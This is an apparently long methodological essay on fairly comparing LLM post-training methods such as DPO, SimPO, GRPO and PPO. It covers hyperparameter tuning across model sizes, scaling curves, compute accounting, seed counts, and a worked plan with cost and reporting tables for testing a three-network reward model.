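Li used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method at every size, but trained all the weights of the models up to 3B and only a LoRA adapter at 7B. To check whether the adapter caused the reversal, Li trained SFT, DPO and SimPO both ways at 3B and found differences of at most 1.6 points. This is only weak evidence that the adapter wasn't the cause, because the strict scores at 3B were so low that format errors could have hidden a real difference.

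Using the same learning rate for two methods at every model size can by itself reverse their ranking. Suppose that methods P and Q, when tuned, reach the same score at both 1.5B and 7B. P's best rate is $4\times10^{-6}$ at 1.5B and $10^{-6}$ at 7B, and Q's is a quarter of P's at each size. If a team uses $10^{-6}$ throughout, Q wins at 1.5B and P wins at 7B, because each wins at the size where that rate is its best.

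SimPO's other settings also look doubtful. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a response and $\gamma$ is a target margin. The policy meets the margin when the average log-probability per token is $\gamma/\beta$ higher in the preferred response than in the rejected one. With Li's values, $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, that gap is 5, so a typical token in the preferred response would have to be about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected response. The loss therefore pushes the two responses apart with nearly the same force at any realistic gap. A search over $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at each size would show whether SimPO's poor results at small sizes come from the method or from these values.

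### Twenty variants of DPO

Li also compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss at 1.5B, using five seeds for each of the 20 losses. The study uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 19 comparisons needs a p-value below 0.0026.

None of the 19 methods beat DPO by this standard. The best was ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and averaged 53.9% to DPO's 49.8% (p = 0.013). Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

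This is good evidence against a very large gain from any of these losses, but it doesn't show that they all equal DPO. An ordinary 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. An alternative that varied as much would have needed a true lead of nearly 8 points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. Most papers on new losses report gains well below that.

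For 12 of the 20 losses, the runs from all five seeds ended with exactly the same training loss, which is hard to reconcile with their different test scores. The five runs may therefore not be fully independent.

### Algorithm, model size and task

Li ranks the choices by their approximate effect on GSM8K: 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for learning from new rollouts instead of stored pairs, and 1 for the form of the loss. The order is plausible, but the sizes are rough. The untrained 3B model scored lower than the untrained 0.5B one, so the figure for model size also includes the effect of format, which is large and erratic. The 0.5B models also answered without solved examples in the prompt, while the 1.5B and 7B models got eight. And 1 point is too low for the loss, since DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO differ by up to 5.6 points at 7B in Li's own results.

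The effect of the algorithm also depends on the test. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and GRPO spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, 0.54 on MATH and 0.47 on the average of three general benchmarks. A single MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods on MATH is probably noise. The models were trained only on GSM8K, so the result suggests that the differences don't carry over to other tasks. The methods might still differ on MATH if the models were trained on it.

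### DPO's best settings at five sizes

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) studied how far the best settings move with model size, but only for DPO. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on about 259,000 preference pairs, varying the learning rate and $\beta$. They scored each model on four chat benchmarks judged by language models and seven benchmarks graded against fixed answers or rules. The project took 11,849 GPU-hours, about 50 times as many as Li's study, which helps explain why few teams tune every method at every size.

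These were the best settings they found, with learning rates in millionths:

| Model size | Learning rate, all 11 benchmarks | β, all 11 | Learning rate, chat only | Learning rate, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 | 0.01 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.7B | 8 | 0.01 | 4 | 8 |
| 4B | 2 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 8B | 1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 14B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4 |

On the overall average, the best learning rate rises between 0.6B and 1.7B and then falls by a factor of 20. The best $\beta$ stays at 0.01, the lowest value tested, so the true optimum may be lower. Several of the best learning rates are also at the edge of the range tested for their model size.

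A bad choice of settings can lower a model's rating by more than DPO raises it. At 4B, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, and the worst settings produced models rated below the SFT model.

### Copied settings and validation loss

On chat benchmarks, Mahadik and colleagues found that settings that did well on small models tended to do badly on large ones. They ranked the nine settings that they had tested at every size. The rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B agreed with each other (correlation 0.70), as did those at 4B, 8B and 14B, but every correlation between the two groups was negative.

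Of the nine DPO settings, the one that worked best at 1.7B gave the worst overall result at 4B. Its learning rate was only twice the best one for 4B, and $\beta$ was the same. Each setting had a single training run, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. Even so, a team that tuned its new method at 4B and copied DPO's settings from 1.7B could easily report a gain that comes from the copied settings.

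The best setting also depends on the dataset. When the researchers repeated the nine settings on UltraFeedback, the best setting on each dataset was the worst on the other at both 8B and 14B. So we can't use their preferred values to tell how far Li's learning rate was from the best one on GSM8K.

Validation loss, the DPO loss on held-out preference pairs, takes little compute to measure but was a poor way to choose settings here. On a scale from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst, the settings with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.53 over all benchmarks and 0.62 on chat. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat. Part of the problem is that $\beta$ appears in the loss, so losses at different values of $\beta$ aren't on the same scale. But even among learning rates at the same $\beta$, the correlation between validation loss and the benchmarks ranged from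 −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size. These results support Zhang and Ranganath's advice to choose DPO checkpoints by win rate.

Short runs on the target model worked better. After about 30% of training, the correlation with the final overall ranking was between 0.63 and 0.90. At 4B, the setting that led at that point also finished best. Training nine settings for 30% of a run and finishing only the leader takes the compute of 3.4 full runs instead of 9, not counting the evaluations. A developer without enough compute to do this for both methods could reduce the number of settings, as long as the baseline gets as many as the new method.

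### A curve with a ceiling and a speed

Training length raises a similar problem, because a method can learn quickly and still end up behind. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study it. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 updates they measured the share of correct responses on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 responses to each, and they fitted the results with

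$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting score, and the ceiling $A$ is the score the curve approaches with unlimited compute. The other two constants describe efficiency. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. At four times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, the model has made 80% of its gain if $B=1$ and 94% if $B=2$.

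Two hypothetical methods, X and Y, both start at 0.30 and have $B=1$. X has a ceiling of 0.60 and gets halfway from its starting value to that ceiling after 1,000 GPU-hours. Y has a ceiling of 0.70 but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

| GPU-hours | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 64,000 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

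Any comparison that stops before 8,000 GPU-hours favours X, however many seeds it uses. That ranking is correct for a training run of 4,000 GPU-hours but wrong for one of 16,000.

### Which choices moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a method close to GRPO and changed one part at a time, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The largest reported change in the fitted ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61, came from using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer. The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different token probabilities, which distorts the ratio in the clipped objective. The higher precision reduced this mismatch.

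DAPO's loss, which keeps PPO's clip but allows larger increases in probability, had a clearly lower ceiling than the GSPO and CISPO losses. GSPO clips the probability ratio of the whole response, while CISPO limits how much weight the ratio can give a token but never removes that token's gradient. Adjusting DAPO's upper clipping limit also changed its ceiling, so a comparison that uses the default limit may underestimate the baseline at any budget.

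Other choices mostly affected speed. Three ways of normalising the advantages gave similar results. Letting the GPUs that generate responses run continuously, instead of waiting for each round of updates, made training much more efficient but raised the ceiling only slightly. Filtering out groups with equal rewards and dropping prompts that had become easy appeared to raise the ceiling in these short runs.

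The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost all the differences in the ceiling disappeared. Going back to DAPO's loss, for example, left the ceiling about the same but lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. The 32-bit fix made little difference to the 8B model in this recipe, though it still helped a larger one. A component's effect on the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe, so a component that improves on plain GRPO may not improve a stronger baseline.

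The longer runs also give better evidence about ceilings because they require much less extrapolation than the short experiments. On ScaleRL's fitted curve, a run has made about 70% of its gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000.

Li's low scores for CISPO, 0.2% at 0.5B and 5.2% at 1.5B, probably reflect the settings or a bug, since CISPO has succeeded elsewhere. Li kept the probability ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, whereas Khatri and colleagues used upper limits from 4 to 8 with no lower limit and found little difference within that range.

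Three larger changes did raise ScaleRL's ceiling:

| Run | Ceiling, A | Halfway point, GPU-hours | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch of 2,048 responses instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer responses, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

The researchers used three runs of the standard recipe to estimate the error in the ceiling at about 0.02, so a difference of 0.035 is probably real, while one of 0.01 could be noise. The larger batch is a real example of the hypothetical method Y. If both runs start at 0.30, the smaller batch is about 7 points ahead at 16,000 GPU-hours on the fitted curves, and the larger batch overtakes it at about 38,000.

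These ceilings apply to held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Runs with smaller batches stopped improving on other benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems were still rising. A higher fitted ceiling is therefore only indirect evidence of a higher ceiling on other benchmarks.

### How far a short run can predict

A team could fit a curve to early results instead of running every method to the end. Khatri and colleagues fitted ScaleRL's curve to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours in one run and closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. In the shorter runs, they fitted data up to 8,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the scores up to 16,000. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score often rises differently.

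The prediction assumes that training stays stable. The researchers' run of a standard GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more responses hit the length limit. A curve fitted to its earlier scores would not have predicted the instability, but the rising share of truncated responses might have.

Very short runs can't identify the ceiling at all. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, the formula reduces to

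$$R(C)\approx R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}^B}\,C^B$$

so the early scores depend on the ceiling and the halfway point only through one fraction. Suppose that two methods start at 0.30 with $B=1$. One has a ceiling of 0.60 and a halfway point of 4,000 GPU-hours, and the other has 0.90 and 8,000. After 1,000 hours their scores are 0.360 and 0.367, a gap that evaluation noise could easily hide. After 64,000 hours they are 0.58 and 0.83.

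The choice of curve matters for the same reason. A power law fitted to the first half of the 100,000-hour run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, while the formula above predicted 0.645, close to where the scores were levelling off.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on more varied tasks in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on mathematics and once on mathematics and code. They fitted two curves, the ScaleRL formula and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, to the first 200 updates and continued training to update 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Both curves predicted mathematics scores and the average over benchmarks well, but predictions for coding and planning were much less reliable.

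The straight line and the ScaleRL curve were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 updates, so a good fit to the early scores couldn't show which would better predict later scores. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included code levelled off as the ScaleRL formula predicted.

The fit couldn't identify the ceiling either. For the mathematics-only run on MATH-500, it explained 98% of the variation in scores but put the ceiling at 100%, the highest value allowed. For the other run on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the estimated ceiling was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted updates. Predicting scores at twice the compute is reasonable for a stable method on tasks like those it trains on, but claims about the ceiling require runs long enough to show the curve flattening.

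### How many sizes and budgets a claim needs

One model size and one training budget are enough for a claim about that size and budget, if both methods are tuned equally and run with enough seeds. A claim that a method works across model sizes needs at least three sizes, spread over the range the claim covers, with both methods tuned at each. Two sizes can show that a ranking changes, but they can't show a trend reversing direction, as DPO's best learning rate did between 0.6B and 4B. Three sizes are still weak evidence about larger models. In Li's study, SimPO came last every time up to 3B, but that ranking did not hold at larger sizes.

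Comparing methods at two training budgets, one four times the other, is a sensible minimum, and reporting scores from the whole run is better. Either way, the scores should cover the longest budget the claim is about. In the invented example, X leads at both 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, but its lead shrinks from 7 points to 4, which is a reason to train longer before calling X the better method. To claim that a method has a higher ceiling, a team should fit a curve to the first half of each method's run, check its prediction against the second half, and repeat the runs to see how much the fitted ceiling varies.

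Many teams have enough compute to test only one model size and one training budget. They can still report a useful result if they state the conditions, as in "On Qwen3-4B, after 500 GPU-hours of training on mathematics, our method scored 2 points higher than GRPO, with both learning rates tuned at that size." The same experiment doesn't support "our method outperforms GRPO", and "our method scales better than GRPO" would require tests at several sizes or budgets showing that the lead grows.

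## A worked plan for one comparison

A team can also use a claim with stated conditions to work out which runs it needs. In an invented example, a team has a new kind of reward model for a 7-billion-parameter assistant. It consists of three networks trained on the same preference pairs with different seeds, and the reward for a response is the lowest of their three scores. The policy gains little by exploiting an error in one network unless the other two make the same error. The standard reward model is a single network of the same size.

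### The claim and the four arms

Before training anything, the team writes down its claim: at equal compute, a 7B assistant trained with the new reward model has a higher win rate than one trained with the standard reward model, under both PPO and GRPO. It also decides that the smallest gain worth detecting is 5 points.

Testing the claim requires four groups of runs, or arms, one for each combination of reward model and optimiser. Compute has to be equal between the two PPO arms and between the two GRPO arms. The claim doesn't compare optimisers, so PPO and GRPO can have different budgets and the study doesn't need a DPO arm.

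The two arms in each pair should differ only in their reward model, so both PPO critics start from the same weights. The team also rescales the two reward models so that their scores for the starting model's responses have the same spread.

The team scores each run by its length-controlled win rate against stored responses from the starting model on 2,000 new prompts, with a judge that was not used in training. The team also compares the two arms of each pair directly, but only as a secondary measure, because a direct comparison doesn't give each run its own score.

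### What one run costs

For a network with $N$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A training pass takes about $6N$, because computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues set out in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) which networks each algorithm runs. The table applies their list to a run of 100,000 rollouts, averaging 1,000 tokens with the prompt, where every network has 7 billion parameters and each rollout serves for one update. The unit is $10^{18}$ operations:

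| Item | Per token | GRPO, standard | GRPO, new | PPO, standard | PPO, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | $2N$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Reference model | $2N$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Reward model | $2N$ or $6N$ | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Updating the policy | $6N$ | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Critic's predictions | $2N$ | – | – | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Updating the critic | $6N$ | – | – | 4.2 | 4.2 |
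| Total | | 8.4 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 16.8 |

A paper should print such a list, because published totals omit different parts of the computation. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts $8N$ per token for GRPO, covering the reference model and the policy update, and does not list generation separately. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) also counts $8N$, but for generation and the update, without a reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes all three and gets $10N$, or $12N$ if the software needs an extra pass to recompute the token probabilities of the policy that generated the rollouts. The extra pass raises the estimate for that paper's GRPO run from $4.4\times10^{17}$ operations to $5.3\times10^{17}$.

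Counting rollouts is no substitute for counting operations. The same paper compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and need only forward passes. The evolution strategies used 4.69 times as many rollouts as GRPO, but GRPO used 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations as they did. In Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), GRPO and a gradient-free search method generated about the same number of responses, but the search used about 30% as many operations as GRPO.

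### Costs outside the run

Both reward models need preference pairs. The team samples four responses to each of 50,000 prompts and has people compare the two that differ most. At $2N$ operations per token, the sampling takes $2.8\times10^{18}$ operations, half of them for responses that nobody labels. The compute total should include those discarded responses. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts all $R$ attempts needed to collect a correct solution to a problem. *sGPO* (2026) likewise includes the compute for a preliminary pass that samples eight responses to every problem.

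Training one reward-model network on the 50,000 pairs, or 100 million tokens, takes another $4.2\times10^{18}$ operations. The new reward model needs three networks, so it takes $12.6\times10^{18}$. How much more the new method costs than the standard one therefore depends on what the team counts. These are the totals for GRPO, again in units of $10^{18}$:

| What the ledger includes | Standard | New | Extra cost of the new method |
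|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, reference model and policy update | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0% |
| The above and reward-model scoring | 8.4 | 11.2 | 33% |
| All costs, reward model used for one run | 15.4 | 26.6 | 73% |
| All costs, reward model shared by 20 runs | 8.8 | 12.0 | 37% |

The choice changes how long the baseline may train. If the developer needs a new reward model for every run, standard GRPO gets 233,000 rollouts at equal compute, compared with 100,000 for the new method. If 20 runs share the reward model, standard GRPO gets 138,000. The team expects to reuse its reward models, so it uses 138,000 rollouts for standard GRPO and, by the same calculation, 123,000 for standard PPO. To limit overoptimisation, each arm may stop early if its validation score has peaked.

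A count of operations leaves out the labels. Suppose a label costs \$1, a GPU-hour costs \$3, and a GPU performs $10^{14}$ useful operations per second. The labels then cost \$50,000, while a standard GRPO run takes 23 GPU-hours and costs \$70. In this study the labels are a shared expense that doesn't favour either reward model. But if a new reward model worked equally well with half the labels, it would save \$25,000, enough for more than 350 of those runs. A comparison at equal operations would not show this main advantage.

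The assumed speed may be optimistic. The GRPO run in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* took 5.71 hours, which implies a speed of about $2\times10^{13}$ operations per second. At that speed, the \$70 run would cost about \$330. The team should time a short run on its own hardware before fixing the budget.

### Operations or hours

Counting operations understates the time spent on generation, which runs much less efficiently than training. Generation accounted for 25% of the operations in a GRPO run described in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, but more than 95% of the training time in the PPO runs by Ivison and colleagues.

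Two papers from 2026 match operations in different ways. *Reuse your FLOPs* plots accuracy against all the operations used for sampling and updates. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* tests a method that trains again on old rollouts, and it matches only the operations used for updates. It argues that this is conservative because its method also generates fewer tokens than plain GRPO, so counting generation would widen its lead. That argument is sound there, but it would fail for the three-network reward model, because leaving out reward scoring would omit operations that fall mostly on the new method.

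The team matches total operations across methods and also reports GPU-hours, which it logs from the first run. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* could compare its methods only on operations because nobody had kept the timings for evolution strategies. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) reports no GPU-hours because its runs shared machines with one another.

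### The same search for every arm

For each arm, the team tests all nine combinations of three learning rates and three KL coefficients. It trains each setting for 30% of a full run and continues the best two to the end, which takes as much compute as 4.1 full runs per arm. It scores the settings on 500 validation prompts that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. The team also searches over three learning rates for each reward model. If the best setting lies at the edge of the grid, the team extends the grid for both arms of the pair.

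Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026) ran a search of this kind in *Let Credit Follow Computation*. Their method, CompPO, is a version of PPO that uses the model's attention, a record of which earlier tokens it draws on, to decide how credit passes between tokens. They ran CompPO and GRPO once at each of the same nine combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient, then trained each method at its best setting with five seeds. CompPO reached 61.4% and GRPO 53.8%. Both scores may be slightly too high because they come from the same 500 problems used to choose the settings. On seven benchmarks not used to choose the settings, CompPO led by 4.3 points.

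The grid omitted batch size, which mattered. The original GRPO runs used four prompts with four responses each. When the team tried eight prompts with eight responses each in a single run, GRPO's benchmark average rose from 57.5 to 60.2 and CompPO's lead shrank to 1.5 points. This wasn't an equal-compute comparison, because the larger batch used four times as many rollouts per update. But it does show the weakness of the first GRPO baseline, which had scored 0.7 points below the untrained model on those benchmarks. The invented team should therefore test a second batch size for each arm at equal compute, even if only at the best learning rate.

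Shi, Kang and Zhu tuned PPO less thoroughly. They compared it with CompPO over six settings in shorter runs, without warming up the critic. They present the result as a test of stability, not a ranking against well-tuned PPO. Limiting the claim this way is reasonable when the search is incomplete.

Choosing checkpoints on the test set would undo much of this care. *VERPO* (2026), which adds token-level guidance from a teacher to GRPO, reports each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the test data. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.3 points better than it is. Every method in the paper was scored this way, so much of the inflation may cancel when methods are compared, but it is larger for methods whose scores fluctuate more. With Qwen3-4B, VERPO's lead over the strongest baseline was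 0.31 points.

### How many seeds

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of an arm's score between training runs with different seeds, and $\Delta$ the true gain the team wants to detect. The number of seeds per arm is about

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $z_\alpha=1.96$, two equal methods have a 5% chance of producing a significant difference. With $z_\beta=0.84$, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\Delta$. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a $\sigma$ of about 5 points in small-scale runs. Detecting a 5-point gain then requires $2\times25\times7.84/25$, or 16 seeds per arm. Detecting a 3-point gain requires 44, and a 2-point gain about 99.

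With 16 seeds per arm, an observed lead becomes significant at about 3.6 points, but with three seeds it would have to exceed 11 points. A three-seed study with this much noise will therefore usually miss a 5-point gain, and if it does detect the gain, it will greatly overstate it.

The $\sigma$ in the formula has to come from independent training runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test set. Reducing that sampling error requires a larger test set, not more seeds. For example, one of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500.

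$\sigma$ can be much smaller than five points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7B models trained on code, and less than 0.5 for 32B models. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7B vision-language model from two different starting points and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, about four seeds per arm are enough to detect a 2-point gain.

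But each of those estimates comes from only three seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, repeated one supervised fine-tuning run with three seeds and got a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Across that interval, the formula gives anywhere from 4 to about 480 seeds per arm to detect a 5-point gain.

The team therefore budgets for a $\sigma$ of 5 points, runs the first ten seeds of every arm, and then estimates the variation from those runs to set the final number of seeds. The script for this step prints only the standard deviations, so nobody can stop the study when the new method happens to be ahead.

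The problem is older than language models. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a field where results depended on initialisation and small implementation choices, and publishing code and seeds became essential to progress.

### What pairing saves

The team can also pair the runs of two arms by seed and analyse the differences within pairs. If the paired scores have a correlation of $r$, the required number of seeds falls by a factor of $1-r$. For a $\sigma$ of 5 points:

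| Correlation between paired runs | Seeds per arm, 5-point gain | Seeds per arm, 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 20 |

When the numbers are this small, the formula underestimates the seeds needed by one or two. The correlation is also hard to guess, because two policies trained with different rewards soon produce different responses. Kulkarni and colleagues' paired runs had more in common, because they trained at most a few hundred weights in some experiments and both methods searched the same random directions for each seed. In one comparison with eight pairs, the gap was 4.8 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 4 points. For unpaired runs with a $\sigma$ of 5, the standard deviation of the differences would be 7.1.

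Reducing the noise itself can save even more seeds. In Verma's experiments, storing the weights as 4-bit numbers cut $\sigma$ to about a third, which lowered one requirement from 56 seeds to about 7. The claim would then apply to models trained with 4-bit weights.

### Seeds for this claim

The claim is that the new reward model helps under both optimisers, so both comparisons have to succeed. If each has an 80% chance of success and the two are independent, the chance that both succeed is only 64%. Raising it to 80% takes 21 seeds per arm. To show instead that the new reward model helps PPO 5 points more than GRPO, the team would need 32 seeds per arm for an 80% chance of success, because the difference between two gains is noisier than either gain.

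The team should also train a new copy of the reward model for each seed. If all 21 runs used the same copy, the result would apply only to that copy, and one that happened to turn out well could make a poor method look good. The team therefore trains 21 copies of each reward model and uses each copy for one PPO run and one GRPO run.

The same formula gives the number of human labels needed to check the judge. If people and the judge disagree on a quarter of the comparisons, the difference between their verdicts has a standard deviation of about 50 points. Detecting a judge that favours one arm by 5 points then requires about 1,600 labelled comparisons per arm.

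With 21 seeds, the whole study would cost:

| Item | Operations, $10^{18}$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 preference labels | – | \$50,000 |
| 6,400 labels to check the judge | – | \$6,400 |
| Judging 87 trained policies | – | \$2,200 |
| Sampling pairs, tuning and training reward models | 406 | \$3,400 |
| Tuning the four arms | 233 | \$1,900 |
| 84 main runs | 1,193 | \$9,900 |
| Three control runs with random rewards | 21 | \$200 |
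| Total | 1,853 | \$74,000 |

The computation takes about 5,100 GPU-hours, or four weeks on eight GPUs. At the slower speed of $2\times10^{13}$ operations per second, it would take more than four months and cost over \$70,000, more than the labels and the judging combined. Testing the second batch size would add to these totals.

### When the plan is too expensive

A small laboratory should first give up collecting its own preference labels, which make up two thirds of the cost. It can train both reward models on a public dataset such as UltraFeedback instead. The comparison stays fair, but its conclusion then applies only to that dataset.

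The PPO arms should be the next cut. They account for 60% of the operations in the main runs, and without them only one comparison has to succeed, so 16 seeds are enough. The claim would then cover only GRPO, not PPO.

Reducing every network to 1.5 billion parameters cuts the remaining computation by almost four fifths. The study would then take about 475 GPU-hours at the assumed speed and cost roughly \$5,500, more than half of it for human labels. Shorter runs would further reduce the computation needed per seed. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, one comparison on a 1.5B model used 36 seeds for each of two methods, and the 72 runs took about 35 hours of training in total.

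The laboratory should keep the equal search and the untouched test set, because without them the result could favour either method by an unknown amount. If it can't run 16 seeds, it should plan to detect a larger effect. Eight seeds per arm give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 7.5 points. With three seeds per arm, it should publish every score and call the study a pilot.

The reduced study could support this claim: "With a 1.5B model trained by GRPO on UltraFeedback, at equal total compute, the three-network reward model led to a higher win rate than the standard one." The average gain, its interval and the number of seeds belong in the same sentence.

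### The reporting table

The team can fill in most of this table before the first run and the rest afterwards:

| What to report | Entry for the full study |
|---|---|
| Claim | Higher win rate with the new reward model at equal compute, under PPO and GRPO; smallest gain of interest 5 points |
| Plan | Date of the plan, and every later change with its reason |
| Starting model | Name, version, and its score with the same prompt and judge |
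| Data | 50,000 preference pairs; training prompts; 500 validation and 2,000 test prompts; check for overlap |
| Reward models | One network or three, 7B each; training settings; accuracy on held-out pairs; rescaling of scores |
| Optimisers | Exact PPO and GRPO objectives, batch and group sizes, critic's starting weights, software versions |
| Tuning | Nine settings per arm, plus a second batch size; validation score of each; chosen setting and stopping point |
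| Run length | Limits of 100,000 rollouts for the new arms, 138,000 for standard GRPO and 123,000 for standard PPO; updates; share of responses cut off |
| Compute per run | Operations for each network; GPU-hours; type of GPU |
| Compute outside the runs | Sampled pairs, reward models, tuning, discarded samples and failed runs; assumed number of runs per reward model |
| Labels | Number, price and source of the labels for training and for checking the judge |
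| Seeds | 21 per arm; what each seed controls; standard deviation within arms and between pairs |
| Main result | Average gain under each optimiser with its 95% interval; score of every run |
| Win rate | Judge and opponent; wins, losses and ties; raw and length-controlled rates; average response length |
| Distance from the starting model | KL divergence of each final policy, with the reward at several KL values |
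| Checks | Direct comparison between arms; human labels for each arm; runs with random rewards |
| Runs left out | Number in each arm, and the rule for excluding them |
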